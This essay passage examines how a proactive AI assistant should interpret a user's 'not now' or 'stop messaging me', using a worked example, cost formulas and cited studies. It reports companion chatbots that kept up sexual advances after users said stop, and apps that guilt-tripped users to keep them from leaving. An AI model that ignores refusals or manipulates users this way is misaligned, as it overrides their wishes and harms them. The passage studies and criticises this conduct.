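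An Android app needs the user's permission to use features such as the microphone. If the user repeatedly denies the app that permission, Android stops showing the request, though she can still grant it in the phone's settings. This treats her repeated denial as a decision and relies on her to find the right setting if she changes her mind. If someone keeps closing a website's permission request without choosing to allow or block it, Chrome blocks the site's requests for a while, then allows them again. Closing a request is weaker evidence of a decision, since the user may have closed it because it was covering what she wanted to read.

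"Not now" falls between these two cases. Unlike someone who closes a box, Mara has answered, but only about the present. That is some reason to prefer Chrome's temporary pause after the second "not now" and Android's lasting silence after a few more. An assistant could also lengthen the wait each time, from a day to a week to a month. This would avoid a sudden jump from "later" to "never", but a user who meant no from the start would have to keep declining for months.

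Counting refusals works badly for alerts the user requested. In the first study by Weber and colleagues, users snoozed 463 of the 1,191 notifications more than once, and one user snoozed a single notification 18 times. More than half of the 463 were from calendar and reminder apps, and 70% of them came back for the last time on the day they first arrived. These users were plainly putting off the tasks, not refusing the reminders. If Mara answers "not now" to her medicine reminder at 10:00, 10:15 and 10:30, the assistant has no good reason to conclude that she wants no more medicine reminders.

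Another objection is that in some cultures a polite guest declines food twice and accepts the third time, so a host who stopped offering after two refusals would send the guest home hungry. People probably don't extend this custom to discounts on headphones, but it shows that the number of refusals means little unless you know what people normally do in that situation.

### What can end or change a request

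The simplest case is when the user states a time. If Mara writes "not until Monday", the assistant may write on Monday, but she hasn't asked it to, and she may no longer be interested in the headphones by then. The stated time can also be vague. Hardly anyone who says "not tonight" at 9:40 pm means to allow a text at 12:01 am, even though the date has changed. The snoozing figures support reading it as "not before morning".

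It is harder to say whether a request with no stated duration can expire. "Not now" almost has to expire, since otherwise the word "now" would add nothing. Weber and colleagues suggest two days as an upper limit for systems that hold notifications back. An assistant could use this limit to decide when to discard an undelivered message, because the message is probably out of date by then. The limit doesn't show that Mara will welcome other messages after two days.

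I think a request to stop suggestions shouldn't expire merely because time has passed, even if some companies prefer a cooldown and some laws set a time limit. Suppose Mara silences the assistant during a bad week in March. She can end the silence with a few words, whereas the assistant can't check whether she still wants silence without breaking it. That difference seems to me to outweigh the argument for expiry, which is that people forget what they have switched off, so Mara might never realise that she missed a useful warning in June.

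*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) gives a contrasting example for a system Yang designed to plan its own messages. A user whose job interview has fallen through asks for space. The assistant stays silent that evening, then writes two days later to see how the user is, as a friend might. The example is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence that people who ask for space want to hear from software two days later. Asking for space after bad news also suggests a temporary need, which "stop messaging me" doesn't.

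The user may write to the assistant again soon after asking it to stop. Suppose Mara asks about tomorrow's weather at 10:15 pm, half an hour after "not now". She is evidently holding her phone, so if she was busy before, she may be free now. But people often pick up a phone for one thing while wanting to avoid everything else on it, so she may want only the weather. The assistant should answer her in either case. In Yang's system, pausing unprompted contact doesn't prevent replies, which is surely right, because someone who asks a question wants the answer.

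Adding a line about the headphones to the assistant's answer wouldn't make her phone buzz again, and after a "not now" it may be the least intrusive way to return to the subject. After "stop messaging me", it would get around her request by putting an unwanted message in the answer. Her question ends the stop only if it shows that she wants the messages back. For example, "what was that about headphones?" would end it for messages about the headphones.

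A company may also launch a new channel after the request, as OpenAI plans to do with email for its dots. Suppose Mara's assistant gains an email address a month after she writes "stop messaging me". If she meant every kind of message, her request covers email even though she couldn't have had it in mind, just as "no visitors" covers people the speaker hasn't met. If she meant only texts, her request doesn't cover email, but she hasn't agreed to emails from the assistant either. The company would still need permission, perhaps from a general agreement she made when she signed up, and her recent complaint about messages makes such an agreement weaker evidence of what she wants now. Either way, the assistant shouldn't start emailing her suggestions or announce the new channel to her, since the announcement would also be an unprompted message.

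The argument is less clear for alerts she requested. If Mara objected only to texts, she may want her medicine reminder moved to a channel that doesn't bother her. That favours telling her about the option the next time she writes, rather than moving the reminder without asking.

Finally, Mara's request to stop should also cover messages that are already scheduled. She objects to messages arriving, and she can't know when the assistant composed them. Even if the assistant scheduled the 9:45 text while it still had permission, that explanation would satisfy very few people. The only good excuse is that the text had already left the company's system and nobody could call it back.

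Yang's design deals with this by treating every unsent message as a plan that the assistant must check again before sending. In one example, a user mentions an interview the next day, and the assistant prepares a good-luck message for the morning. The user then says the interview has been cancelled. Yang's system rereads the conversation before sending and cancels the message, which a simple timer would still send. If the user writes while the assistant is composing a message, the system discards the draft and starts again with the new information. For plans hours or days ahead, the system can store just a time to reconsider, without drafting a message.

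The same design shows how confusing "stop" with "not now" can lead to a mistake. Yang lets users limit how long the assistant may stay silent before it must write. Temporary restrictions such as quiet hours only postpone that message, and the assistant has to reconsider as soon as they lift. Turning off the limit removes the obligation. Quiet hours are a reasonable way to handle "not now", but if the software handled "stop messaging me" the same way, the assistant would write to Mara as soon as the restriction ended.

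Messages the assistant holds back can also pile up. One participant interviewed by Weber and colleagues worried about snoozing too many notifications to the same time and proposed an evening overview instead. If "not now" lasts until morning and four tips have accumulated, sending all four at 9 am would be a poor way to honour the request. The assistant could drop the stale ones and mention the rest in a single message.

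### Why one new request doesn't cancel the stop

A hotel guest tells the front desk to put no calls through to her room, then asks for a wake-up call at seven. Any competent clerk will ring her at seven and keep holding the other calls. The two instructions conflict only over the wake-up call, so the clerk can make an exception for it and otherwise follow the first instruction. Treating the second as cancelling the first would mean assuming that she had changed her mind about callers she didn't mention. She may have made both requests because she needs to sleep.

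The same reasoning applies if Mara writes "stop messaging me" on Monday and "remind me to ring the dentist at three" on Wednesday. The reminder should arrive at three, and the shopping tips shouldn't come back with it. The exception must also cover whatever Mara needs to act on the reminder. If the dentist's number has changed, the assistant may say so in the same message, but it may not add that electric toothbrushes are on sale.

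Mara can ask for a reminder and still want the assistant to stay silent otherwise. A company might object that her request shows she is using the assistant again, so its silence no longer suits her. But the request shows that she finds the assistant useful for reminders, while her complaint was about suggestions, and plenty of people want an assistant that speaks only when asked. If specific requests cancelled the general one, she couldn't have both silence and reminders, and she would have to repeat her complaint every time she set an alarm.

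A series of exceptions can still end in a change of mind. If Mara later asks for alerts about headphones, then running shoes, then "anything good in the sales", the last request is broad enough to replace whatever she had said about shopping tips. It would have done so even if she had made it first, because its effect depends on what it covers. It still gives the assistant no reason to resume suggestions on other subjects.

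The order of the requests also matters. Mara asks for the dentist reminder on Wednesday, after asking for silence on Monday, so she must want this message despite her earlier request, unless she has forgotten it. She set up the medicine reminder before she complained, so it can't show what she wanted afterwards. Her evident goal of taking the medicine is good evidence for keeping that reminder, but it is less direct than a later request.

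### Mara's "not now", from tonight to the third time

Mara replies "not now" to the headphones text at 9:40 pm. The assistant should send no more shopping tips that evening, because whether she is busy, tired or politely refusing, she doesn't want them at least for now. The 10 pm medicine reminder is separate, because "not now" answered an offer of headphones and she chose the reminder's time herself. She may have meant "leave me alone tonight", but her reply gives no particular reason to think so.

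Now suppose the sale ends at midnight, and the assistant is deciding whether to text her again at 11:30, before "later" becomes too late. If the first text mentioned the deadline, she already has everything she needs to decide on her phone, and a second text would mostly serve the shop. If the first text left the deadline out, the assistant has a slightly better excuse to write, but I think it should still let the offer lapse, because 11:30 on the same night falls within almost any sensible meaning of "now".

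If "not now" was a postponement, it has probably expired by the next morning. If the assistant checks the price again and the headphones are still cheap, it could mention them once, preferably in the 7 am briefing, which arrives as usual. If Mara doesn't respond, it should not bring them up again. She has had two chances to show interest, and a third mention would treat her silence as another "not now".

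Over the following two weeks, the assistant texts her about a rucksack and then about running shoes, and she answers "not now" both times. We can use Bayes' rule, again with invented figures, to estimate roughly how likely it is that she doesn't want shopping tips at all. Say the chance was 30% at the start. If she doesn't want tips, there is an 80% chance that she will answer any given one with "not now". If she does want them, there is a 40% chance that a tip will reach her at a bad moment and get the same answer. That 40% might be 70% if all the tips arrive at around 9:40 pm, when she tends to be busy.

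| Times Mara has said "not now" | Chance she wants no tips, if they came at various hours | Chance she wants no tips, if all came at about 9:40 pm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One | 46% | 33% |
| Two | 63% | 36% |
| Three | 77% | 39% |

If the tips came at various hours, her third "not now" is fairly likely to be a refusal. The assistant should then stop sending shopping tips until she asks for them again. The briefing and the medicine reminders should continue, because she hasn't objected to either.

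If every tip came at 9:40 pm, three refusals are better evidence that she dislikes texts at that hour than that she doesn't want shopping tips. The assistant should therefore stop sending tips in the evening, but it could reasonably try one more during the day. If she replied "not now" to that one, the chance that she wants no tips would rise from 39% to 56%, a bigger change than the three evening replies produced together.

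## What does it cost to read the request too narrowly or too broadly?

Whether the assistant should send Mara a message depends on how likely she is to want it stopped and on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose there is a 60% chance that "stop messaging me" covers the next shopping tip, and the same chance that it covers the 10 pm medicine reminder. If the assistant wrongly stops the tip, she misses a discount, but if it wrongly stops the reminder, she may miss a dose.

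### When unwanted messages keep coming

Interruptions bother people even when they haven't asked for quiet. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on notifications, describes experiments in which interruptions left people annoyed and anxious. Their anxiety rose more when they were interrupted in the middle of a task than at the end. *The Effects of Smartphones on Well-Being* (2020) reports a 14-day field experiment in which getting phone notifications in three daily batches made people happier and less stressed than getting them as usual.

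People may also dislike an interruption but like its content. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested PEARL, an AI helper for a game, with ten players. Four of them complained about advice they hadn't asked for, and one said PEARL commented on every change before the player had finished making it. Several of the same players liked PEARL's explanations when they went looking for them. So a company that sees Mara buying things on sale can't conclude that texts about sales do her no harm.

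A message sent after someone has asked for quiet also shows her that asking made no difference. Some of the clearest evidence of how people react comes from reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) started with 154,315 Google Play reviews of the app from 2017 to 2023. Leaving out very short and long reviews, it kept 35,105 negative ones. A language model picked out complaints of sexual harassment, and the researchers checked its selections by hand, which left 800 reviews. Of these, 177 (22.1%) described advances that persisted, often after the user had said "no" or "stop". In 85 reviews (10.6%), which could overlap with the 177, users described safety controls that failed. They had downvoted the messages, typed stop phrases or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother", but the chatbot carried on. They called it creepy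 and complained that it never learned.

Those percentages are shares of harassment complaints, so they don't show how many Replika users had this experience. The complaints also concern sexual content in chats rather than unprompted messages, and a sexual advance is far worse than a text about headphones. The frustration of using a control and seeing it do nothing probably carries over to Mara's case.

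Saying goodbye is a milder signal than asking for silence, but some apps still try to keep the user from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly with six companion apps and then say it was leaving, collecting 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used tactics to hold the user back, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion named Flourish, used none of these tactics.

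De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a bot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. All five kinds of manipulative reply kept people writing for longer than a neutral one. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

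Unwanted messages can also make people miss the ones they need. American phones make the same sound for a flood warning as for an Amber Alert about a missing child. CBS News interviewed a woman who was beside the Guadalupe River during one of the country's deadliest flash floods. She mistook the first two flood warnings for Amber Alerts. Her family survived, but by the time they understood, the water had cut off every way out. This is only one account, but Mara could easily start ignoring her medicine reminders along with the shopping tips, because both arrive in the same text thread.

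### When wanted messages stop

The main evidence on what people lose when messages stop comes from studies of reminders in health care. *Use of Mobile Phone Text Message Reminders in Health Care Services*, a review of 60 studies, found that 46 reported better outcomes. Of the 30 that measured whether patients kept to their medication or treatment, 24 found an improvement. These results probably overstate the benefit a little, since researchers are more likely to publish successes.

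Reminders also seem to help people turn up. In *Effectiveness of mobile-phone short message service (SMS) reminders for ophthalmology outpatient appointments*, patients missed 18.1% of eye appointments without a text reminder and 11.2% with one. Only 447 of the 9,959 appointments had a reminder, though, and the researchers didn't assign reminders at random, so the patients who got one may have been more likely to attend anyway.

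A broad reading of "stop" can take appointment reminders away from people who were complaining about something else. In *Factors Associated With Opting Out of Automated Text and Telephone Messages*, Steiner, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied a year of messages to 428,242 adults from Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health insurer that also runs clinics. A patient who replied to any text asking to stop got no more texts of any kind. Appointment reminders prompted 2.05 such replies per 1,000 texts, while three information campaigns, such as one encouraging members to use Kaiser's own clinics over the holidays, prompted 19.11 per 1,000. The campaigns made up under 6% of the texts but led to 27% of the opt-outs, which came from 2,421 people. The gap between the two rates suggests that many of them were tired of announcements and lost their appointment reminders by text as well, though some surely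 wanted no texts at all. Steiner and colleagues didn't report whether these people went on to miss appointments, and some could still get reminders by phone or email.

Kaiser treated automated phone calls differently. Opting out of a call stopped only calls for the same purpose, and of the 4,392 people who did so, only 185 later opted out of calls for another purpose. This is weak support for reading refusals narrowly, because more than 90% of the calls were appointment reminders and many of these people may have had no other calls to refuse.

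The stakes are higher with emergency alerts. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Seventh Report and Order and Eleventh Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which 17.5% of adults with cell phones had turned off at least one type of alert. Texas Standard reports that the figure was about 30% in Texas, the highest of any state.

People sometimes give up alerts they want because they can't refuse only the ones they don't want. At 4:52 am on 4 October 2024, phones across Texas sounded an alert about a man wanted over the injury of a police officer. The FCC received more than 4,500 complaints, though many people copied theirs from a Reddit post. 404 Media's *'Scared the Life Out of Me'* published a selection, including one from a person some 700 miles from the incident who had turned off every alert, including weather warnings,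 because the phone offered no narrower way to block similar ones.

Workplace assistants have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *End User Notification controls in Copilot*, a post on the customer forum of the assistant maker Moveworks, nicole.hulst (2024) warned that staff with many open support tickets would mute the bot entirely if they couldn't mute some of its notifications. Another customer wrote the following August that blocking the bot was the only option, and that people who blocked it couldn't use it when they needed it. In both Texas and these offices, people who couldn't stop only some of the messages chose to stop them all. If an assistant keeps sending Mara tips, she may therefore block it and lose the medicine reminders too.

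Even people who choose silence find it has drawbacks. Pielot and Rello (2016), in *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, asked 30 people to switch off all notifications for a day. They felt less distracted and more productive, but also less connected, and they worried about not answering others quickly enough. Afterwards 73.3% said they intended to switch off some notifications, a more selective wish than the silence they had just tried. *NotiMind* (2017) describes an earlier study by Iqbal and Horvitz in which office workers turned off email alerts for a week and some began checking their email more often. They could do that because they knew the alerts were off, whereas Mara can't make up for a missing reminder if she believes it is still coming.

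### Which mistakes come to light, and who gains from them

If the assistant reads Mara's request too narrowly, she finds out when the next message arrives, but if it reads the request too broadly, no message comes and she may assume it was a quiet week. In the Kaiser records, 58 of the people who were mistakenly texted after opting out opted out again, so Steiner and colleagues could count them. The records contain no such count for missing reminders, since nobody texted to complain about one.

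Software also usually collects more feedback on unwanted messages than on messages users wanted but never received. According to *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), many systems that offer help unasked mainly let users respond to help they can see, for example by dismissing or ignoring it. A company that tunes its assistant by counting complaints will therefore tend to make it too quiet.

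Misreading a reply as a refusal can also have lasting effects. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares what companion and assistant systems do when a user turns down a suggestion. In the assistant Leon, a language model judges whether the reply was a refusal, and if so the system stores a lasting rule. In Miru, a companion app, the refusal becomes part of the agent's record of how close it is to the user, which she may never see. Either system could misread a hesitant "maybe later" as a refusal, and the user can't correct a rule or record she doesn't know about.

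Reading a request too narrowly can also go unnoticed. Some people ask twice, then give up and ignore the messages, and others delete the app without saying why. If Mara says nothing after another shopping tip, that is weak evidence that she didn't mind it.

The company, however, usually has an interest in continuing. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay. In the goodbye experiment, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral reply, compared with 3.60 after a reply saying the bot had one more thing to tell them.

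Some of these tricks drive customers away, which might lead companies to hold back. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine getting one of these replies and to rate, out of 100, how likely they were to give up the app. A reply in which the bot grabbed the user's arm scored 74, against 46 for a neutral one. But the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, scored 43, which was not reliably different from neutral. These ratings come from people imagining a fictional app, so they may not predict what customers do. Still, a company that watched its own figures would see a clear gain from the "one more thing" reply and little sign that it drove customers away.

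A company that earns a commission on headphones is in a similar position. It can see every sale that followed a text, but its accounts don't record Mara's irritation. Its estimate of how little an extra text bothers her therefore deserves some suspicion, even if the people who made it were honest. The incentive varies by message and company. Nobody earns much from a medicine reminder, and an employer who pays for a workplace assistant gets less for its money when staff block it.

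### How sure the assistant needs to be

We can form a rule by combining the two harms with the probability *p* that Mara meant to stop this kind of message. Let *N* be the harm to her if the AI reads her request too narrowly and wrongly continues, and *B* the harm to her if it reads the request too broadly and wrongly stops.

If the assistant continues, it does harm *N* with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pN*. If it stops, it does harm *B* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping is the better choice when

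*pN* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*N* + *B*) > *B*, so the assistant should stop when

*p* > *B* / (*N* + *B*).

If sending an unwanted message and stopping a wanted one are equally bad, the assistant should stop a message when it is more than 50% sure the request covers it. The worse it would be for the user to miss the message, the surer the assistant must be before stopping it.

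The table uses invented costs and sets *p* at 60%. *N* is 4 throughout, on the assumption that one unwanted text annoys Mara about as much as another.

| Message | *B* | Threshold | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping tip | 1 | 20% | 2.4 | 0.4 | Stop |
| Briefing she seldom opens | 2 | 33% | 2.4 | 0.8 | Stop |
| Briefing she reads every morning | 8 | 67% | 2.4 | 3.2 | Continue |
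| Medicine reminder | 20 | 83% | 2.4 | 8.0 | Continue for now |

So Mara's shopping tips stop and her medicine reminders continue, even though both decisions rest on the same sentence and the same doubt about what it means. The earlier estimates, 97% for the next shopping text and 37% to 53% for the reminder, lead to the same decisions.

Nobody can say whether a missed reminder is exactly five times as bad as an unwanted one, but the rule doesn't need that much precision. At 60%, the decision changes where *B* is one and a half times *N*, so the assistant only has to judge whether losing the message would be clearly worse for Mara than getting it against her wishes. That is easy to judge for the tip and the reminder but hard for the briefing, because the answer depends on whether she reads it.

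The estimates of both harms should include later effects. If each unwanted tip carries a 10% chance that Mara blocks the assistant and loses her reminders, which are worth 20, that risk adds 2 to *N*. The threshold for tips then falls from 20% to about 14%. Unnoticed mistakes matter even more. If the assistant wrongly stops the reminder and she doesn't notice for ten nights, the harm is closer to 200 than 20. If it wrongly sends the reminder, she will probably object the same night, so that harm stays at 4. With these values, the threshold for the reminder is 98%.

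A company can also get the answer it wants by choosing the numbers that go into the calculation. Suppose it adds 9 to *B* for the sales it would lose by stopping the tips. The threshold rises from 20% to 71%, so at 60% Mara keeps getting them. The company shouldn't count its lost sales, because the calculation is meant to estimate what Mara would want. One crude safeguard would be to let the company use the calculation to continue a doubtful message only if it earns nothing from that message.

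### Whether a refusal is something to weigh at all

Many people will think this whole approach is wrong, because Mara decides who may contact her and doesn't owe anyone a good reason. If she tells a neighbour to stop phoning, he has no right to keep calling just because he has concluded that his calls are good for her. Putting a 20 beside her medicine reminder seems just as presumptuous. Banks, by contrast, have worried that customers might miss a warning they need if rules make a single "stop" end every kind of message. But adults are entitled to refuse useful things, including medicine.

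The best reply is that the calculation estimates what Mara decided, not whether she decided well. It applies only when her meaning is in doubt. In that case, her authority isn't a clear reason for silence, because she also used it to set up the reminder. Cancelling the reminder on a guess could override her just as much as sending it could. The neighbour's case is different because she never asked him to phone.

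Yang makes a similar distinction. Yang credits the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with the view that software acting on its own initiative should weigh uncertainty about the user's goals, the benefits and drawbacks of intervening, and her attention. But in Yang's design, the assistant must respect the user's authorisation, her quiet hours and limits on how often it may write, whatever the result of that weighing.

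The formula can't draw that line by itself. Suppose Mara writes "stop everything, including my medicine reminders". Her meaning is clear, and the assistant might put the chance that it covers the reminders at 99%. If *B* were 1,000, the threshold would be 99.6% and the reminders would continue. With a large enough *B*, they would continue whatever she wrote, which is what the objection warns about. So when a refusal is clear, the assistant has to stop the reminders regardless of the formula, even if it has reason to think that she will regret it.

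"Stop everything" on its own is harder to interpret. "Everything" can have unspoken limits, as "every bottle" does, and Mara was replying to a text about headphones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she meant the reminders too. If stopping them by mistake would make her miss one reminder, the threshold for stopping is 83%, so they stop. If she would miss ten, the threshold is 98%, so they continue, even though she said "everything" and nothing in her message suggests an exception.

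The second result seems wrong. The medicine's importance is a reason to doubt that Mara meant to cancel the reminder, but the 90% already accounts for that. If the assistant also demands near-certainty because the medicine is important, her refusal counts for less the more she needs the message. The arithmetic permits this, because the likelihood of a mistake is separate from its severity. Someone who believes the decision is Mara's has to limit how much proof she must give, and no formula determines that limit. A plain "stop everything" should probably be enough. The assistant would then cancel the reminder, subject to whatever it may ask her first.

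The FCC has openly put people's safety ahead of their wishes. In its 2025 order, it declined to let people permanently switch off the sound and vibration of all emergency alerts, because they might then fail to notice a warning of immediate danger. Americans can turn off most types of alert, but not National Alerts, which come from the president or the head of the federal emergency agency. A request to silence those is clear, so the defence for refusing it has to be that some warnings matter enough to override a person's wishes, and that a public body answerable to the law may decide which. A company selling an assistant would struggle to claim that role, and a reminder to one person is not a warning of a national emergency.

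A stricter version of the objection is that doubt should always count against the sender. Namvarpour and colleagues borrow the idea of *affirmative consent* from feminist writing on sexual harassment. Such consent must be voluntary, informed, specific, easy to withdraw and no burden to give or refuse. By that standard, the shopping tips have to stop because Mara never specifically agreed to them, but the medicine reminder can continue because she did agree to it. The two approaches differ only on the briefing she reads every morning. It would continue under the calculation because she would miss it, but stop under affirmative consent because she never chose it. If the assistant's maker profits from the briefing, stopping it is the safer choice, since Mara will notice by five past seven that it is missing and can ask for it back.

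Namvarpour and colleagues also suggest giving users a foolproof safeword, a fixed phrase that immediately ends an unwanted interaction. For unprompted messages, a company could tell Mara in advance that one phrase stops everything, including reminders, and program the software to obey it without interpretation. The assistant could still weigh the harms of reading her too narrowly or too broadly when she says something vaguer. But the phrase would help only if she remembered it at 9:40 pm, and having stop phrases did not spare Replika's users from unwanted interactions.

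## When should the assistant ask what the user meant?

Asking Mara would be the quickest way to find out what she meant by "stop messaging me", but the question would break her request if she meant every message. If she meant only the shopping tips, one short question could prevent weeks of missed reminders.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from each email a person opened how likely she was to want a meeting added to her calendar. It could then fill in the appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

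Horvitz compared these options by *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by how likely it is. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| LookOut's choice | She wants the appointment | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when the chance that she wants the appointment is below 29%, fill it in when the chance is above 75%, and ask when the chance is between the two. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, since it delays someone who wants the appointment and bothers someone who doesn't. It is still the best choice in the middle range because neither of those outcomes is very bad.

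LookOut's users could set these two thresholds. If someone answered the program's question with "not now" or "go away", an animated character nodded and vanished. Horvitz could treat the two phrases alike because each refused only one offer about one email. But Mara's reply may affect every message the assistant would otherwise send her.

### When a question is worth its cost

The cost model from the previous section can include asking as a third option, besides continuing to send a message (expected cost *pN*) and stopping it (expected cost (1 − *p*)*B*). Even the option with the lower expected cost may be wrong, and asking can save at most that expected cost.

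Let *q* be the harm the question itself does and *r* the chance that Mara answers. If she answers, the assistant does what she wants and makes no mistake. If she doesn't, it falls back on its best guess. So asking costs *q* plus (1 − *r*) times the cost of that guess, and it is worthwhile when

*q* < *r* × the smaller of *pN* and (1 − *p*)*B*.

The table keeps the earlier invented costs, with *N* at 4 and *p* at 60%. It sets *q* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5.

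| Message | *B* | Best guess | Cost of that guess | Saved by asking | Asking is worthwhile if *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping tip | 1 | Stop | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% and 40% |
| Briefing she seldom opens | 2 | Stop | 0.8 | 0.4 | 15% and 70% |
| Briefing she reads every morning | 8 | Continue | 2.4 | 1.2 | 15% and 93% |
| Medicine reminder | 20 | Continue | 2.4 | 1.2 | 15% and 97% |

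Asking about shopping tips would have a benefit of 0.2 and a burden of 0.3, so the assistant should stop them without asking. For the medicine reminders, the benefit of asking is four times the burden, so the assistant should ask. The last column again shows the range between Horvitz's two thresholds. The assistant should continue without asking below that range and stop without asking above it.

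Asking about the medicine reminder reduces the loss no more than asking about a favourite briefing, because the assistant's best guess is to keep sending both. Mara is already protected from missing a dose, so the question can only spare her the annoyance of unwanted messages. The importance of the medicine makes more difference when the assistant would otherwise stop the reminder. In the earlier "stop everything" example, there was a 90% chance that Mara meant her reminders too, and the best guess was to stop them, with a loss of 2.0. Asking would reduce the loss by 1.0, so it is well worth doing.

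Like the rule for stopping, this formula shouldn't override a clear refusal. If a mistake would make Mara miss ten reminders, the formula favors asking even if there is only a 1% chance that she misspoke, but the question would only make her refuse again.

Researchers have tested a more general version of this rule. Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to 1956. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model list what the user might want, estimate how likely each possibility was, and imagine the possible answers to each question. The model asked only if the expected improvement in its final choice exceeded a set penalty per question.

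Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, ignores how serious a mistake would be. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves, and their calculation assumes that every question gets an answer.

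### What the formula assumes about the answer

The formula above also assumes that Mara's answer is right and that the assistant understands it. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember users' preferences, uses a model in which asking carries a fixed penalty and the answer is sometimes wrong. In Mara's case, if one answer in ten leads the assistant to do the opposite of what she wants, asking about the reminders saves 0.68 instead of 1.2. If one in five does, it saves only 0.16, which is less than the penalty for asking. Most of that reduction comes from cases where Mara wants her reminders but the assistant misreads her answer and cancels them.

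The wording of the question matters because some wordings make the answer ambiguous. If the assistant asks "Do you want only your reminders?" and Mara says "no", she may want more than the reminders or nothing at all. Her answer to "Should I stop your medicine reminders too?" would be much harder to misread.

The formula also treats each kind of message separately, although one question can settle several. Asking about the briefing and the reminders together would save 2.4 with only one question, provided Mara wants the same thing for both. If she wants the reminders but not the briefing, she has to write a longer answer and is probably less likely to reply.

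### If she doesn't answer

So far the assistant has learned nothing from Mara's silence. But someone who wants to be left alone is less likely to answer a question than someone who wants to keep her reminders. Suppose people answer 30% of the time if they want the reminders stopped and 80% of the time if they want them kept.

Now imagine 100 people in Mara's position. Sixty want the reminders stopped, and 42 of them stay silent. Forty want the reminders kept, and 8 of them stay silent. Half still answer, but 42 of the 50 silent people want the reminders stopped. Silence therefore raises the probability that Mara wants them stopped from 60% to 84%, slightly above the 83% at which the assistant should stop them.

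The question about reminders also becomes less useful. Most of the people who answer want to keep their reminders, which the assistant would have sent anyway. Only 18 of the 100 want the reminders stopped and say so. If the assistant ignores silence, asking therefore saves 0.72 instead of 1.2. Asking about shopping tips becomes more useful, because the people who answer are mostly those who want the tips back. It saves 0.32 instead of 0.2, about equal to the burden of asking.

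An estimate of 84% is too close to the 83% threshold to justify cancelling a medicine reminder. Mara might have put her phone down, fallen asleep or started driving, and if those explanations are more common than the example assumes, her silence is much weaker evidence of what she meant. The threshold also rises to 98% once it accounts for mistakes that go unnoticed.

LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then treated silence as a refusal, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That works for an offer, because a user who ignores it misses only help she never asked for. If Mara ignores a question about her reminders, the assistant should keep to its provisional reading and leave the tips off and the reminders on. It shouldn't ask again, because a second question would interrupt her just as much and she may not answer that either. If she later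 writes about something else, the assistant can mention that the reminders are still on.

### Whether people welcome questions

People seem to like clarifying questions when they have asked for help. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. An AI assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the others a recommendation straight away. On seven-point scales, people who had answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9) and felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9). Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

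These people were waiting for an answer, whereas Mara wants the exchange to end. The researchers had also picked the best of several candidate questions. So the experiment suggests a good question isn't annoying in itself, but it doesn't justify a low *q* for someone who has just asked for silence.

Zheng and colleagues also found that people accepted 52% of flawed recommendations unchanged if the assistant had asked questions first, compared with 39% if it hadn't. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of the three recommendations each person saw. In one, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock herself, then recommended one she could install but that would arrive after her deadline. People were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They also spent less time reading when the assistant had asked questions,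 an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

Asking Mara about her reminders could have the same effect. After she answers, she may assume that the assistant has settled everything correctly and pay less attention to what it says about her briefing.

People's answers can also leave out what the assistant needs. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people work with a planning agent on jobs such as scheduling drivers. Each person knew facts that the agent lacked, such as that a driver had to be back by 10:00. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the user omitted it only 7% of the time, so tests with simulated users can make asking look more useful than it is.

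In the formula, *r* should therefore be the chance of a *useful* answer. If Mara replies half the time and 43% of her replies don't resolve the question, *r* falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. The expected benefit of asking about her reminders would then be about 0.7, which is still greater than the burden of the question. The 43% figure is probably too pessimistic here, because saying whether you want a reminder is easier than planning a delivery route.

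Frequent questions also wear people down. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic described the problem as approval fatigue. Someone who approves almost everything may have stopped reading the requests, though perhaps most of them deserved approval. If Mara's assistant asked about every complaint, it would gradually learn less from her answers.

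### Whether language models ask

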